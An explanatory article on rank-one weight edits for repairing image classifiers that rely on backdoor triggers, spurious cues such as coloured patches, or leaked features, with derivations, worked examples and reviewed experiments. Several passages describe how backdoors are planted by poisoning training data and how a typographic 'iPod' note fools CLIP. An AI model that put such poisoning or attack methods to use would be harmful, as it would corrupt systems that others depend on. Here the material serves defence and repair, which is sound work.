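# Rank-one weight edits that remove an image classifier's reliance on non-robust features

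## What does it mean for an image classifier to rely on a non-robust feature?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "benign mole". It learns from thousands or millions of labelled examples, and it can pick up any pattern that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to the object, such as a sticker, a watermark or a grassy background. When the pattern later disappears, or when somebody adds it on purpose, the classifier makes mistakes. A rank-one edit is one way to repair a trained classifier with this fault. It is a small change to the weights of a single layer, and one pair of images can be enough to make it.

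Most of the classifiers in this line of research are convolutional networks. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, give a compact account of the machinery. The network passes the image through a stack of layers, and each layer computes

$$a_i = \phi(W_i a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

Layer $i$ of an image classifier multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights $W_i$, adds a constant offset $b_i$ and applies a simple non-linear function $\phi$ to produce the layer's activations. In a convolutional layer, the activations form a block whose height and width correspond to positions in the image and whose depth consists of channels. Each channel holds the output of one filter, a small set of weights that the layer applies at every position. At each position, the layer therefore has a vector with one number per channel, which describes the area around that position. The last layer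 produces a probability for each class, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights so that the predictions on the training images match their labels as closely as possible, an objective that does not distinguish a bird's beak from the water behind the bird.

### Two senses of "non-robust"

The term comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images with a change too small for a person to notice that nevertheless flips the classifier's answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

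$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an adversary may make within some permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label well on ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse its relation to the label.

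To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images very slightly, so that a standard classifier assigned them to a different class, and then relabelled them with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A network trained on it still reached good accuracy on unaltered test images, so the tiny changes must have carried patterns that predict the classes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, report that this theory of adversarial examples is widely accepted, but argue that it leaves out examples that exploit a weakness specific to one set of weights. When they built examples that did not fool other networks trained in the same way, the classifier gave about 86% of them their original label again after random flips, crops and similar adjustments.

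Research on editing uses "non-robust" more broadly. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, contrast their focus on robustness for natural images with the work of Ilyas and colleagues. They count a feature as robust if its contribution to the prediction stays roughly constant when conditions vary a little. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to weight edits in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*. They describe each failure with two images, a corrupted one that contains the unwanted cue and a cleansed one that is the same picture without it. In this broader sense, a non-robust feature is a cue that helps a classifier on its training data but fails, or can be exploited, when conditions change.

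Yang and colleagues set aside adversarial attacks because, they argue, these often require full access to the model. Their edits target logos, coloured patches and blocks of pixels, and success against those is not evidence that an edited network would resist adversarial perturbations.

### Triggers, spurious cues and leaked features

A backdoor, also known as a neural Trojan, is a rule that an attacker plants in a network during training. It makes the network return the class the attacker wants whenever an image contains a chosen mark, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant the rule by adding images that contain the trigger to the training set under a false label. Gu and colleagues did this with traffic signs. Their network's accuracy on ordinary signs was less than one percentage point below that of a clean network, but it classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as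 a speed limit sign. Very few false examples are needed. Yang and colleagues blended a half-transparent Firefox logo into 1% of the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and into only 0.1% of those of the much larger ImageNet, and labeled all of them as the first class. The logo is a highly predictive feature in the training data because every image that contains it has the same label.

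With a spurious correlation, the labels are all correct and the cue got into the data by accident. The standard medical example is the ISIC archive of skin photographs, which developers use to train networks to tell benign from malignant lesions. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces the problem to a study of moles in children, in which investigators placed large coloured patches next to healthy lesions. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, found such patches in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones, and a network trained on the archive learned to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless. In *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a network trained on a version of the archive with patches in 9,209 of its 19,370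 benign images did no better than chance on benign lesions once the patches were gone. More dangerously, a network may classify a melanoma as benign because there is a coloured patch beside it.

Feature leakage occurs when input gradients highlight a part of an image that carries no information about its class. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) introduced the term in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* and built a dataset, BlockMNIST, to demonstrate it. Each image stacks two square blocks in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other, the null block, contains the same line pattern in every image. Shah and colleagues then computed input gradients, which measure how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in each pixel and which many people read as a map of what mattered to the decision. In standard networks,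 the gradients highlighted both the digit and the null block. When they rebuilt the dataset with the digit always on top, the gradients no longer highlighted the null block. They concluded that importance "leaks" into a region because other images in the dataset have their digit there.

Yang and colleagues describe leakage as a classifier relying on uninformative artefacts as part of its evidence, and count it as a third kind of unreliable behaviour. The original experiment supports a weaker claim. The networks of Shah and colleagues classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and their predictions hardly ever changed when every pixel of the null block was set to zero. This suggests that they did not rely on the null block in the way the skin classifier relies on patches. The null block also fits the definition of a non-robust feature poorly, since it never helped to predict anything. An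 edit that reduces leakage improves the map but may not improve the classifier's decisions.

### What test accuracy misses

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on test images held back from training. All three faults can go undetected by this check, for different reasons.

High test accuracy does not rule out a backdoor, a spurious cue or feature leakage. A backdoor goes unnoticed because the owner's test images do not contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues' definition of a successful attack requires the network to meet the buyer's accuracy target on held-out images, since the buyer would otherwise reject it. A spurious cue goes unnoticed because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same coincidence. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives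 the example of a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers on the X-rays. This problem, also called the Clever Hans effect, persists in newer architectures. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) examined only ImageNet pictures that the networks had classified correctly, and in some classes found many where the decision depended strongly on watermarks or background. Accuracy cannot reveal feature leakage either, because it is calculated from the network's answers and does not depend on which pixels received the credit.

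Experiments on repair use several metrics together. One is overall accuracy, the share of correct answers on the ordinary test set. It shows how much harm a repair does, since a careless change to the weights will damage predictions that were correct before, but it can't be used to detect the original fault.

For backdoors, the companion measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of images with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's class. It makes sense to exclude images that truly belong to that class, because classifying them correctly would otherwise count as a successful attack.

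For spurious cues Yang and colleagues compare two accuracies within the same class:

$$\text{spurious gap} = \text{accuracy with the cue} - \text{accuracy without it}.$$

Suppose a clinic has 100 photographs of benign moles and pastes a coloured patch into a copy of each. The classifier gets 95 of the patched copies right but only 75 of the originals. The gap is 20 percentage points, and the goal is zero. On a test set that mixed the two kinds equally, the same classifier would score 85% on benign moles, which would not look odd. A repair that changed the scores to 78% on the patched copies and 76% on the originals would have worked, because it would shrink the gap to 2 points without lowering accuracy on the originals. A repair that left both scores at 10% would reduce the gap to zero but be useless, so the gap means little without the accuracy on the originals.

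The invented case uses the same moles twice, but real comparisons often cannot. In the experiments of Rieger and colleagues, a standard network had an AUC of 0.93 on the whole ISIC test set and 0.87 on the images without patches. (AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one.) Most of this difference seems to come from the patched images being easier to classify even without the shortcut, since a network that had never seen a patched image in training scored 0.93 and 0.88. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) offers a possible reason, which is that lesions in the patched images appear at a consistently smaller scale. A gap between two different sets of images therefore combines the effect of the cue with other differences between the sets. Because the patches appear in only one class, the gap also does not directly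 measure how many melanomas a patch would disguise.

Worst-group accuracy is a broader measure of reliance. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the data into groups, one for each combination of label and cue, and reports accuracy on the group where the network does worst. Its Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The measure is still in use, for instance in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). That paper also points out the measure's main drawback, which is that someone has to know the cue and label the images for it, which is expensive, and the labeled cue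 may not be the one the network uses.

### The usual repair

The obvious remedy is to fix the data and train again. For a backdoor, that means finding and removing the poisoned images; for a spurious cue, it means removing the cue from the images or collecting new ones without it. Fine-tuning takes less compute than retraining from scratch because it continues training the finished network on a smaller set of new examples, and it preserves most of what the weights already encode. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes local fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights of only one layer, from global fine-tuning, which adjusts that layer and every later one.

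Even so, the new examples can be hard to obtain. Networks learn to associate cows with grass because photographers usually find cows in pastures, and Santurkar and colleagues point out the difficulty of photographing them in a variety of other places. For the skin photographs, Yang and colleagues had to cover the patches by hand with skin copied from elsewhere in the same image. Delzer and Bender found that many correction methods also need to know which images contain the cue, and that when counterexamples are rare, the validation set has too few of them to choose reliably between a method's settings.

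Further training does not guarantee that a network will stop relying on a cue, either. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored network for American traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones. The trigger still worked, lowering accuracy by 25% on average when it was present. The retraining did not target the trigger, so it is not a fair test of fine-tuning as a repair, but it shows that a planted rule can survive substantial further training. Santurkar and colleagues argue more generally that data are an indirect way to specify behaviour. If a developer fine-tunes a network on cars with wooden wheels, the developer cannot easily predict whether it will then recognise a scooter with wooden wheels. They wanted a method that takes one example of the cue and changes how a layer responds to it wherever it appears, in any class.

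## How does a rank-one edit change what one layer does?

Santurkar and colleagues adapted their method from research on generators, which are networks that produce images instead of labelling them. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) wanted to use a handful of examples to change a rule inside a trained generator, for instance so that it would draw trees wherever it used to draw church domes. Adjusting all the weights to reproduce the altered examples, with a penalty for changing other images, generalised poorly, because with so many free weights the generator could match the few examples without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Bau and colleagues therefore edited a single layer, compared that layer's outputs instead of finished images, and constrained the weight change to act on only one direction of the layer's input, which makes the edit rank-one.

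### A matrix as a memory

Ignore for now the offset and the non-linear function in a real layer. What remains is a matrix $W$ that turns an incoming vector, the key $k$, into an outgoing vector, the value $v$:

$$v \approx Wk.$$

Engineers call a matrix used in this way a linear associative memory. It stores key-value pairs, and multiplying it by a key retrieves the matching value.

Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, built such a matrix by adding up outer products. The outer product $vk^\top$ is a table of all the products of a number from $v$ with a number from $k$, with one row per number in $v$ and one column per number in $k$. Leaving out a scaling constant, the memory is $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$, and retrieving the $j$-th value gives

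$$W k_j = v_j\,(k_j^\top k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i^\top k_j).$$

If the keys are orthogonal and have length one, the first term is exactly $v_j$ and the sum is zero. If the keys are not orthogonal, the sum adds portions of the other values, which Kohonen called crosstalk. With the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, for example, looking up the first key returns the first value plus 0.6 times the second. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, arrived at the same construction as a model of the brain. In that model, the connection between two nerve cells changes in proportion to the product of their activities, and recall produces the right pattern plus a calculable amount of noise from the other stored patterns.

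Crosstalk can be useful because a key that resembles a stored key retrieves something close to the stored value. When Kohonen simulated a memory for patterns on a grid of 140 points, a fragment of a stored pattern was enough to recover most of the whole. An edit to a classifier depends on this property, since a trigger will rarely produce exactly the same activations in two images.

Keys in a trained network are not at right angles, and there are far more of them than the layer has input channels. Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973), in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, dealt with both problems by choosing the matrix that minimises the total squared error over all pairs. Write the keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$. The best $W$ then satisfies what statisticians call the normal equation,

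$$W K K^\top = V K^\top.$$

Recall is now perfect whenever no key is a weighted sum of the others, which is a much milder condition than requiring the keys to be at right angles. When there are too many keys to meet this condition, the matrix recalls the values as closely as possible overall. The product $KK^\top$ is the matrix of key statistics, $C$. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly each input channel is active over all the keys, and its other entries show which channels tend to be active together.

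### Turning a convolution into a matrix

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position, but its weights can still be arranged as a single matrix $W$. Bau and colleagues give the example of a layer with 512 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, whose weights form a 256 × 512 × 3 × 3 block. They treat the 512 numbers at a single input location as the key. That location affects the output at its own position and the eight around it, with 256 numbers at each. The value therefore has 2,304 numbers, and $W$ is a 2,304 × 512 matrix. The layer's full output is the sum of the overlapping 3 × 3 patterns from all locations. This arrangement uses the same 1,179,648 weights and leaves the computation unchanged.

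Software often arranges them differently. *Parallel Multi Channel Convolution using General Matrix Multiplication* (2017) describes a scheme called im2col, in which the program copies each patch of input under a filter into one column of a matrix and unrolls each filter into a row of another. This is done for speed, because computing the sums directly makes poor use of the computer's memory, according to *Modular Block-diagonal Curvature Approximations for Feedforward Architectures* (2019). For the layer above, a key would then be a whole patch of 4,608 numbers, a value would be the 256 numbers at one position, and $W$ would be 256 × 4,608.

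If the keys are patches, an edit can respond to a spatial arrangement, such as a bright spot to the left of a dark one, but $C$, which must be estimated and inverted, has 81 times as many entries. If the keys are single locations, $C$ is only 512 × 512. This option assumes that the activations at one location mean much the same thing whatever surrounds them. Bau and colleagues tested this assumption by rendering small patches of activations in isolation and comparing the results with patches cut from complete images. The assumption held best in layers 6 to 11 of StyleGANv2 and from layer 4 onwards in Progressive GAN. Both networks generate images, so the result does not establish which layers of a classifier satisfy the assumption.

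### Deriving the edit

Suppose now that one key, $k^*$, should return a new value, $v^*$. In the repairs of Yang and colleagues, $k^*$ comes from the corrupted image and $v^*$ is what the same layer returns for the cleansed image. The new matrix $W'$ must satisfy this demand exactly and otherwise keep the squared error on the stored pairs as small as possible:

$$\min_{W'} \; \tfrac12\,\lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k^* = v^*.$$

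Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who used the same edit to change facts in a language model, write out the solution in full. It uses the standard method of Lagrange multipliers, which adds the constraint to the objective with one multiplier for each number in $v^*$. Call the vector of multipliers $\Lambda$:

$$L(W', \Lambda) = \tfrac12\,\lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 - \Lambda^\top (W'k^* - v^*).$$

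Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives

$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k^{*\top}.$$

The old matrix satisfied $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Subtracting one equation from the other removes $V$ altogether and leaves $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^{*\top}$. If $C$ has an inverse, then because $C$ is symmetric,

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top.$$

The constraint $W'k^* = v^*$ fixes the multipliers:

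$$\Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}.$$

The derivation assumes that $W$ is the least-squares solution for some set of stored values $V$. A real network gets its weights from training on labels, but the assumption still holds if we define $V$ as the layer's current outputs, $V = WK$. The normal equation is then satisfied automatically, and the objective becomes to change those outputs as little as possible, which was also Bau and colleagues' original aim.

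The correction, $v^* - Wk^*$, is the difference between the output the layer should give and the output it gives now. The vector $C^{-1}k^*$ is the input direction that triggers the correction. Multiplying $k^*$ by $C^{-1}$ plays down what $k^*$ shares with ordinary keys and emphasises what is unusual about it. The denominator is a single number that scales the correction so that $k^*$ receives all of it. Every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row vector, $(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$, so the matrix has rank one. In the layer with 1,179,648 weights, every weight may change, but only the 2,304 entries of $\Lambda$ have to be chosen. The direction depends only on the key and $C$, so a developer can compute $C$ once and reuse it for any later edit of the layer.

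The same formulas give the effect on any other key:

$$W'k = Wk + s(k)\,(v^* - Wk^*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}.$$

The edit applies the same correction to the layer's output for every key $k$, scaled by a factor $s(k)$. This factor is 1 for $k^*$ and 0 for any key orthogonal to $C^{-1}k^*$. It can also be negative, which reverses the correction. The formula does not depend on the image's class, so an edit made with a picture of a car can also change how the layer responds to a scooter if the two produce similar keys.

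The total disturbance, which is the sum of squared changes over all stored keys, is $\lVert v^* - Wk^* \rVert^2 / (k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*)$, the smallest possible for any matrix that meets the constraint. The denominator is large when $k^*$ points in a direction that stored keys seldom occupy, so editing an unusual-looking cue disturbs their outputs less than editing a common one.

A softer version of the problem treats the new pair as one more item to fit, with no guarantee of an exact match. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used it to insert thousands of facts into language models at once. With the new keys in a matrix $K_1$, the corresponding corrections in $R$ and the old key statistics in $C_0$, their change to the weights is

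$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

For a single key, this edit has the same direction as the exact edit but applies only a fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the correction, where $q = k^{*\top}C_0^{-1}k^*$. With many keys, the change is no longer rank-one, since its rank can be as high as the number of keys.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Take a layer with two input channels, of which the first responds to the object and the second to a trigger. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that the layer passes its input on unchanged. The stored keys are $(1, 0)$ three times, for clean images, and $(1, 1)$ once, for an image with the trigger. The key statistics and their inverse are

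$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac13 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer should treat the triggered image like a clean one, so $k^* = (1, 1)$ and $v^* = (1, 0)$. The correction is $(1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1)$, which means "subtract one from the trigger channel". The direction is $C^{-1}k^* = (0, 1)$. Although $k^*$ contains the object and the trigger in equal parts, multiplying by $C^{-1}$ has removed the object completely, because the object is present in every stored key. The denominator is 1, so

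$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited layer deletes the trigger channel and leaves the clean key $(1, 0)$ exactly as it was.

Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix shows what $C$ contributes. The direction is then $k^*$ itself, $(1, 1)$, half of which is the object. The triggered key still maps to $(1, 0)$, but the clean key also receives half of the correction and maps to $(1, -0.5)$.

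Now suppose that the second channel is also a real feature. A grassy background, for instance, might mislead a classifier about cows but be good evidence for a golf course. Add three legitimate keys $(0, 1)$ to the original four, which gives

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k^* = (0.2,\ 0.2).$$

Object and trigger are now equally common, so $C^{-1}$ weights them equally. The edit is the same as with the identity matrix, and it damages both kinds of clean key.

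| Key statistics used | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| $C$ from the first four keys | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Identity in place of $C$ | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| $C$ with three keys (0, 1) added | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) |

No choice of matrix would avoid this damage. Since $(1, 1)$ is the sum of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, any linear layer that removes one unit from the trigger channel for the sum must remove one unit in total from the two parts. With $a$ stored keys $(1, 0)$ and $b$ stored keys $(0, 1)$, least squares removes $b/(a+b)$ from each key of the first kind and $a/(a+b)$ from each key of the second. If 97 keys show the object alone and three show the legitimate feature alone, the object loses 0.03 and the feature loses 0.97. Because the rarer kind of key loses more, a small drop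 in overall accuracy could hide the near-total loss of a rare but legitimate use of the cue. Editing another layer might avoid the conflict if that layer had a separate channel for the combination of object and trigger.

The number of triggered keys does not affect $W'$ as long as there is at least one. Ten copies of $(1, 1)$ would give the same $W'$ as one, because the constraint already fixes the output for that key and the remaining keys determine everything else. With no triggered key, the original $C$ would be $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, which has no inverse, so it matters whether $k^*$ lies in the span of the stored keys.

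### Edits to non-linear layers

In practice, $C$ has to be estimated from a sample, because nobody records all the keys from training. Santurkar and colleagues computed it from the keys of the entire test set, and Meng, Bau and colleagues computed it from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The non-linear function is a bigger difference. Santurkar and colleagues define one layer as a convolution, followed by batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, and then a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They change the weights of the convolution but compare the output after the ReLU with the target, so the closed formula for $\Lambda$ no longer applies. If a ReLU were added to the two-dimensional example, any edit that brought the trigger channel to zero or below would produce the target $(1, 0)$, so many different edits would be correct. The ReLU would also hide some of the damage.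 The clean key that went to $(1, -0.5)$ would come out as $(1, 0)$ again, although the legitimate key $(0, 1)$ would still lose half its strength.

Bau and colleagues keep the direction and search for the rest. They fix $d = C^{-1}k^*$, write $f(k; W)$ for the whole layer including its non-linear steps, and look for

$$\Lambda_1 = \arg\min_{\Lambda}\, \lVert v^* - f(k^*;\, W + \Lambda d^\top) \rVert.$$

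This is reasonable because $d$ depends only on the layer's inputs. A key with $d^\top k = 0$ gives the same output as before, regardless of $\Lambda$ and any later non-linear steps. For other keys, the guarantee of minimum disturbance applies only to the matrix's output before the ReLU. The hard constraint also becomes soft, since the search may stop before it reaches $v^*$.

In practice, they usually let an ordinary optimiser adjust the whole weight matrix rather than search over $\Lambda$ directly. Every ten steps, they project the accumulated change $\Delta W$ back onto the permitted direction by replacing it with $\Delta W\,dd^\top/(d^\top d)$, and they continue for about two thousand steps. Yang and colleagues also project every ten steps when they edit classifiers.

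The dome experiment suggests that restricting the direction and using the projection greatly reduce side effects without weakening the edit. The rank-one edit with projection turned 48.65% of the dome pixels into trees. Outside the domes, the images changed by only 0.03 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference on which identical images score zero. When Bau and colleagues optimised the same layer without restricting the direction, 41.32% of the dome pixels changed and the side effects rose to 0.45. Fine-tuning every weight changed only 10.16% of the dome pixels, with side effects of 0.31.

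The comparison between projection and a direct search over $\Lambda$ is less clear. The direct search converted more of the domes (59.43%), but its side effects were 0.13. Both methods search the same set of matrices, so the difference must come from the optimiser's path and stopping point. When Bau and colleagues turned domes into spires with a rank-ten edit, projection did better on both measures. When an iterative search finds $\Lambda$, the algebra fixes the edit's direction but does not determine how well the edit works.

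### From many locations to one direction

The derivation uses a single key, but an image has a key at every location in the layer's grid of activations. A 14 × 14 grid has 196 locations, and a logo might cover a dozen of them, each with a slightly different key. Allowing a separate direction for each of those locations gives an edit of rank twelve. To keep the edit at rank one, the developer has to summarise the twelve keys in one direction.

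Bau and colleagues do this after whitening the keys. Whitening multiplies every key by

$$Z = C^{-1/2} = U\Sigma^{-1/2}U^\top,$$

where $C = U\Sigma U^\top$ is the decomposition of $C$ into its eigenvectors $U$ and eigenvalues $\Sigma$. The transformation shrinks the directions in which ordinary keys are large and stretches those in which they are small, until the keys are spread equally in every direction. It also gives a simple picture of the edit. The quantity $k^{*\top}C^{-1}k$, which determines how much of the correction a key receives, is just the ordinary dot product of the two whitened keys. In the worked example, the raw keys $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are 45 degrees apart. After whitening with the first $C$ they are at right angles, which is Kohonen's condition for recall without crosstalk.

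Bau and colleagues find the top eigenvector $q$ of the sum of the outer products of the whitened keys from the chosen locations, which is the direction in which those keys are largest overall. Multiplying by $Z$ again gives the edit direction, $d = Zq$. With only one location, $d$ is again $C^{-1}k^*$, up to a scale that $\Lambda$ absorbs. They justify this choice with information theory. If ordinary keys follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $C$, a key with a large whitened length is improbable and takes more bits to describe, so the top eigenvector preserves as much as one direction can of what distinguishes the selected keys.

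In Santurkar and colleagues' formula, $d$ is instead the top eigenvector of the raw keys, and the multiplication by $C^{-1}$ comes afterwards. The two methods agree for one location but can disagree for several. Suppose the first channel varies strongly in all images and the second hardly at all, so that $C = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, and the trigger covers two locations with the keys $(5, 1)$ and $(-5, 1)$. The two keys share their activity in the second channel, so the edit should respond to that channel. But the raw keys are largest along the first channel, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ does not change that direction, so the edit would respond to the first channel. After whitening, the keys are $(0.5, 1)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$, and the top eigenvector points along the second channel.

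The choice of locations also affects the result. In the dome experiment, a direction from a single image converted 39.72% of the dome pixels, while a direction from several images converted 48.65% with the same side effects. Yang and colleagues also whiten the keys, but they use the whole image. This avoids annotating the cue's location, but the keys then include many background locations outside the cue.

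In the experiment closest to removing a spurious cue from a classifier, Bau and colleagues removed watermarks from the output of the church generator, which had learned from stock photographs to put text over some of its images. They marked the text in ten generated images and used those locations to find one direction. Their target was one image from which they had already removed the watermark by a cruder method, switching off the 30 channels most closely associated with text. Of 1,000 images from the original generator, 64 had visible text in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 channels removed all the text in the middle but left it at the bottom of six images. Switching off 60 channels still left text at the bottom of four images and began to distort the buildings. The rank-one edit left no text in either place, so it did better than the method that had supplied its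 target, presumably because the single direction picked out what the watermarks had in common. The experiment did not test whether such an edit would stop a classifier from relying on watermarks.

### Residual blocks

Many image classifiers, including ResNets, are built from residual blocks. Each block has a skip connection that carries the block's input past its layers unchanged and adds it to their output. If the input already contains a signal from the trigger, that signal bypasses an edit made to those layers. Santurkar and colleagues point out that this can weaken the edit or cancel it.

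In the two-dimensional example, suppose for simplicity that the same vector enters the layer and the skip connection, so the block returns $k + Wk$. When $W$ is the identity, a clean key $(1, 0)$ produces $(2, 0)$ and a triggered key $(1, 1)$ produces $(2, 2)$. The earlier edit deletes the trigger channel from the layer's output, but the skip connection still supplies one unit of it, so the block returns $(2, 1)$ for the triggered key, which retains half the trigger signal.

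For this reason Santurkar and colleagues edit only the last convolution in each block and count the skip connection as part of the layer's output. The target for the triggered key is then the block's clean output, $(2, 0)$, which requires the layer itself to return $(1, -1)$. With the original $C$ the edited matrix becomes

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer now subtracts the trigger signal that arrives through the skip connection, and the clean key still produces $(2, 0)$. In a real block, the skip connection carries the block's input, while the key of the last convolution is the output of the layers before it. These vectors differ, so the subtraction can be accurate only to the extent that the amount of trigger signal in the key predicts the amount in the block's input.

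## What did the first edits of image classifiers show?

A developer can judge an edit to a generator by looking at the pictures it produces. A classifier returns only a label, so Santurkar and colleagues used a pair of images to specify the new value and tested their edits on sets of photographs. They started with two small sets of real photographs and then used a much larger set of artificially altered ones.

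### The recipe

Suppose a network fails to recognise vehicles with wooden wheels. The developer takes a photograph $x$ of a car with ordinary wheels and makes a copy $x'$ in which the wheels are wooden. These two images are the exemplar pair. To edit a layer $L$, the developer then does three things:

1. Run the altered image $x'$ through the network up to layer $L$ and record the vectors that enter the layer. These are the keys $k^*_{ij}$, one for each location $(i, j)$.
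2. Run the original image $x$ through the network and record the vectors that leave layer $L$. These are the values $v^*_{ij}$.
3. Search for the rank-one change that brings the layer's output for the keys as close as possible to the values:

$$\min_{\Lambda} \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \lVert v^*_{ij} - f(k^*_{ij};\, W') \rVert \quad \text{with} \quad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^\top.$$

Here $S$ is the set of locations that the wheels cover, $f$ is the whole layer, including its non-linear steps, and $d$ is the single direction that summarises the keys. If there are several exemplar pairs, $S$ includes the relevant locations from all of them.

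This procedure does not use the image's class (here, car), because the target is the layer's own response to an ordinary wheel. The drawback is that if the network misclassifies the original image $x$, a perfect edit will make it misclassify $x'$ in the same way.

Yang and colleagues call $x'$ the corrupted image and $x$ the cleansed one. Starting from the cleansed image is convenient because pasting a cue into a photograph is usually easier than removing one.

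For comparison, Santurkar and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks on the same altered images, updating either one layer or that layer and all later ones. Unlike editing, fine-tuning needs the correct label.

### The word "iPod"

The experiment closest to removing a spurious cue used CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. CLIP can sort pictures into any list of classes described in words, without further training on those classes. Goh and colleagues had reported in 2021 that a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it could make CLIP classify various household objects as iPods. They called this a typographic attack.

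Santurkar and colleagues reproduced the attack by photographing six objects with a smartphone: a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, a roll of toilet paper, a vase and a wine bottle. CLIP classified the objects correctly when the paper on them was blank, so the writing caused the errors.

They then made two separate edits, each from a single pair of images. One pair used a photograph of a teapot with the handwritten note, and the other used an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the typed word "iPod" pasted on it. They made the clean image in each pair by covering the text with a white patch.

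Each edit alone corrected all the errors. The can opener result is more convincing because the test objects did not include a can opener, and the word was typed for the edit but handwritten on the test objects. The edit must have responded to something the typed and handwritten words have in common.

Fine-tuning did less well than the edit. In the predictions that Santurkar and colleagues show, local fine-tuning still classified the mug, the toilet paper and the vase as iPods. Global fine-tuning classified five of the six objects correctly but labeled the vase a teapot, the class of its training image. It also made CLIP significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures of iPods, whereas the edit caused no substantial loss of accuracy on clean images, including those of real iPods. Global fine-tuning worked only with particular settings, and Santurkar and colleagues suggest that it may have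 corrected the errors by shifting the network's general preference for some classes over others.

The experiment used only six photographs, all with the same word on the paper. An attacker who knew about the edit could write something else, and the experiment provides no evidence that the edited network would ignore that too.

### Vehicles on snow

Snow is a less clear-cut case because it is a normal part of many scenes. Santurkar and colleagues edited VGG16, a convolutional network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In snowy scenes, it had classified a car wheel and a traffic light as snowploughs and a motor scooter as a snowmobile. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, trace such errors to a shortage of training images of vehicles in snow, which often leads a network to learn to classify a vehicle in snow as a snowplough.

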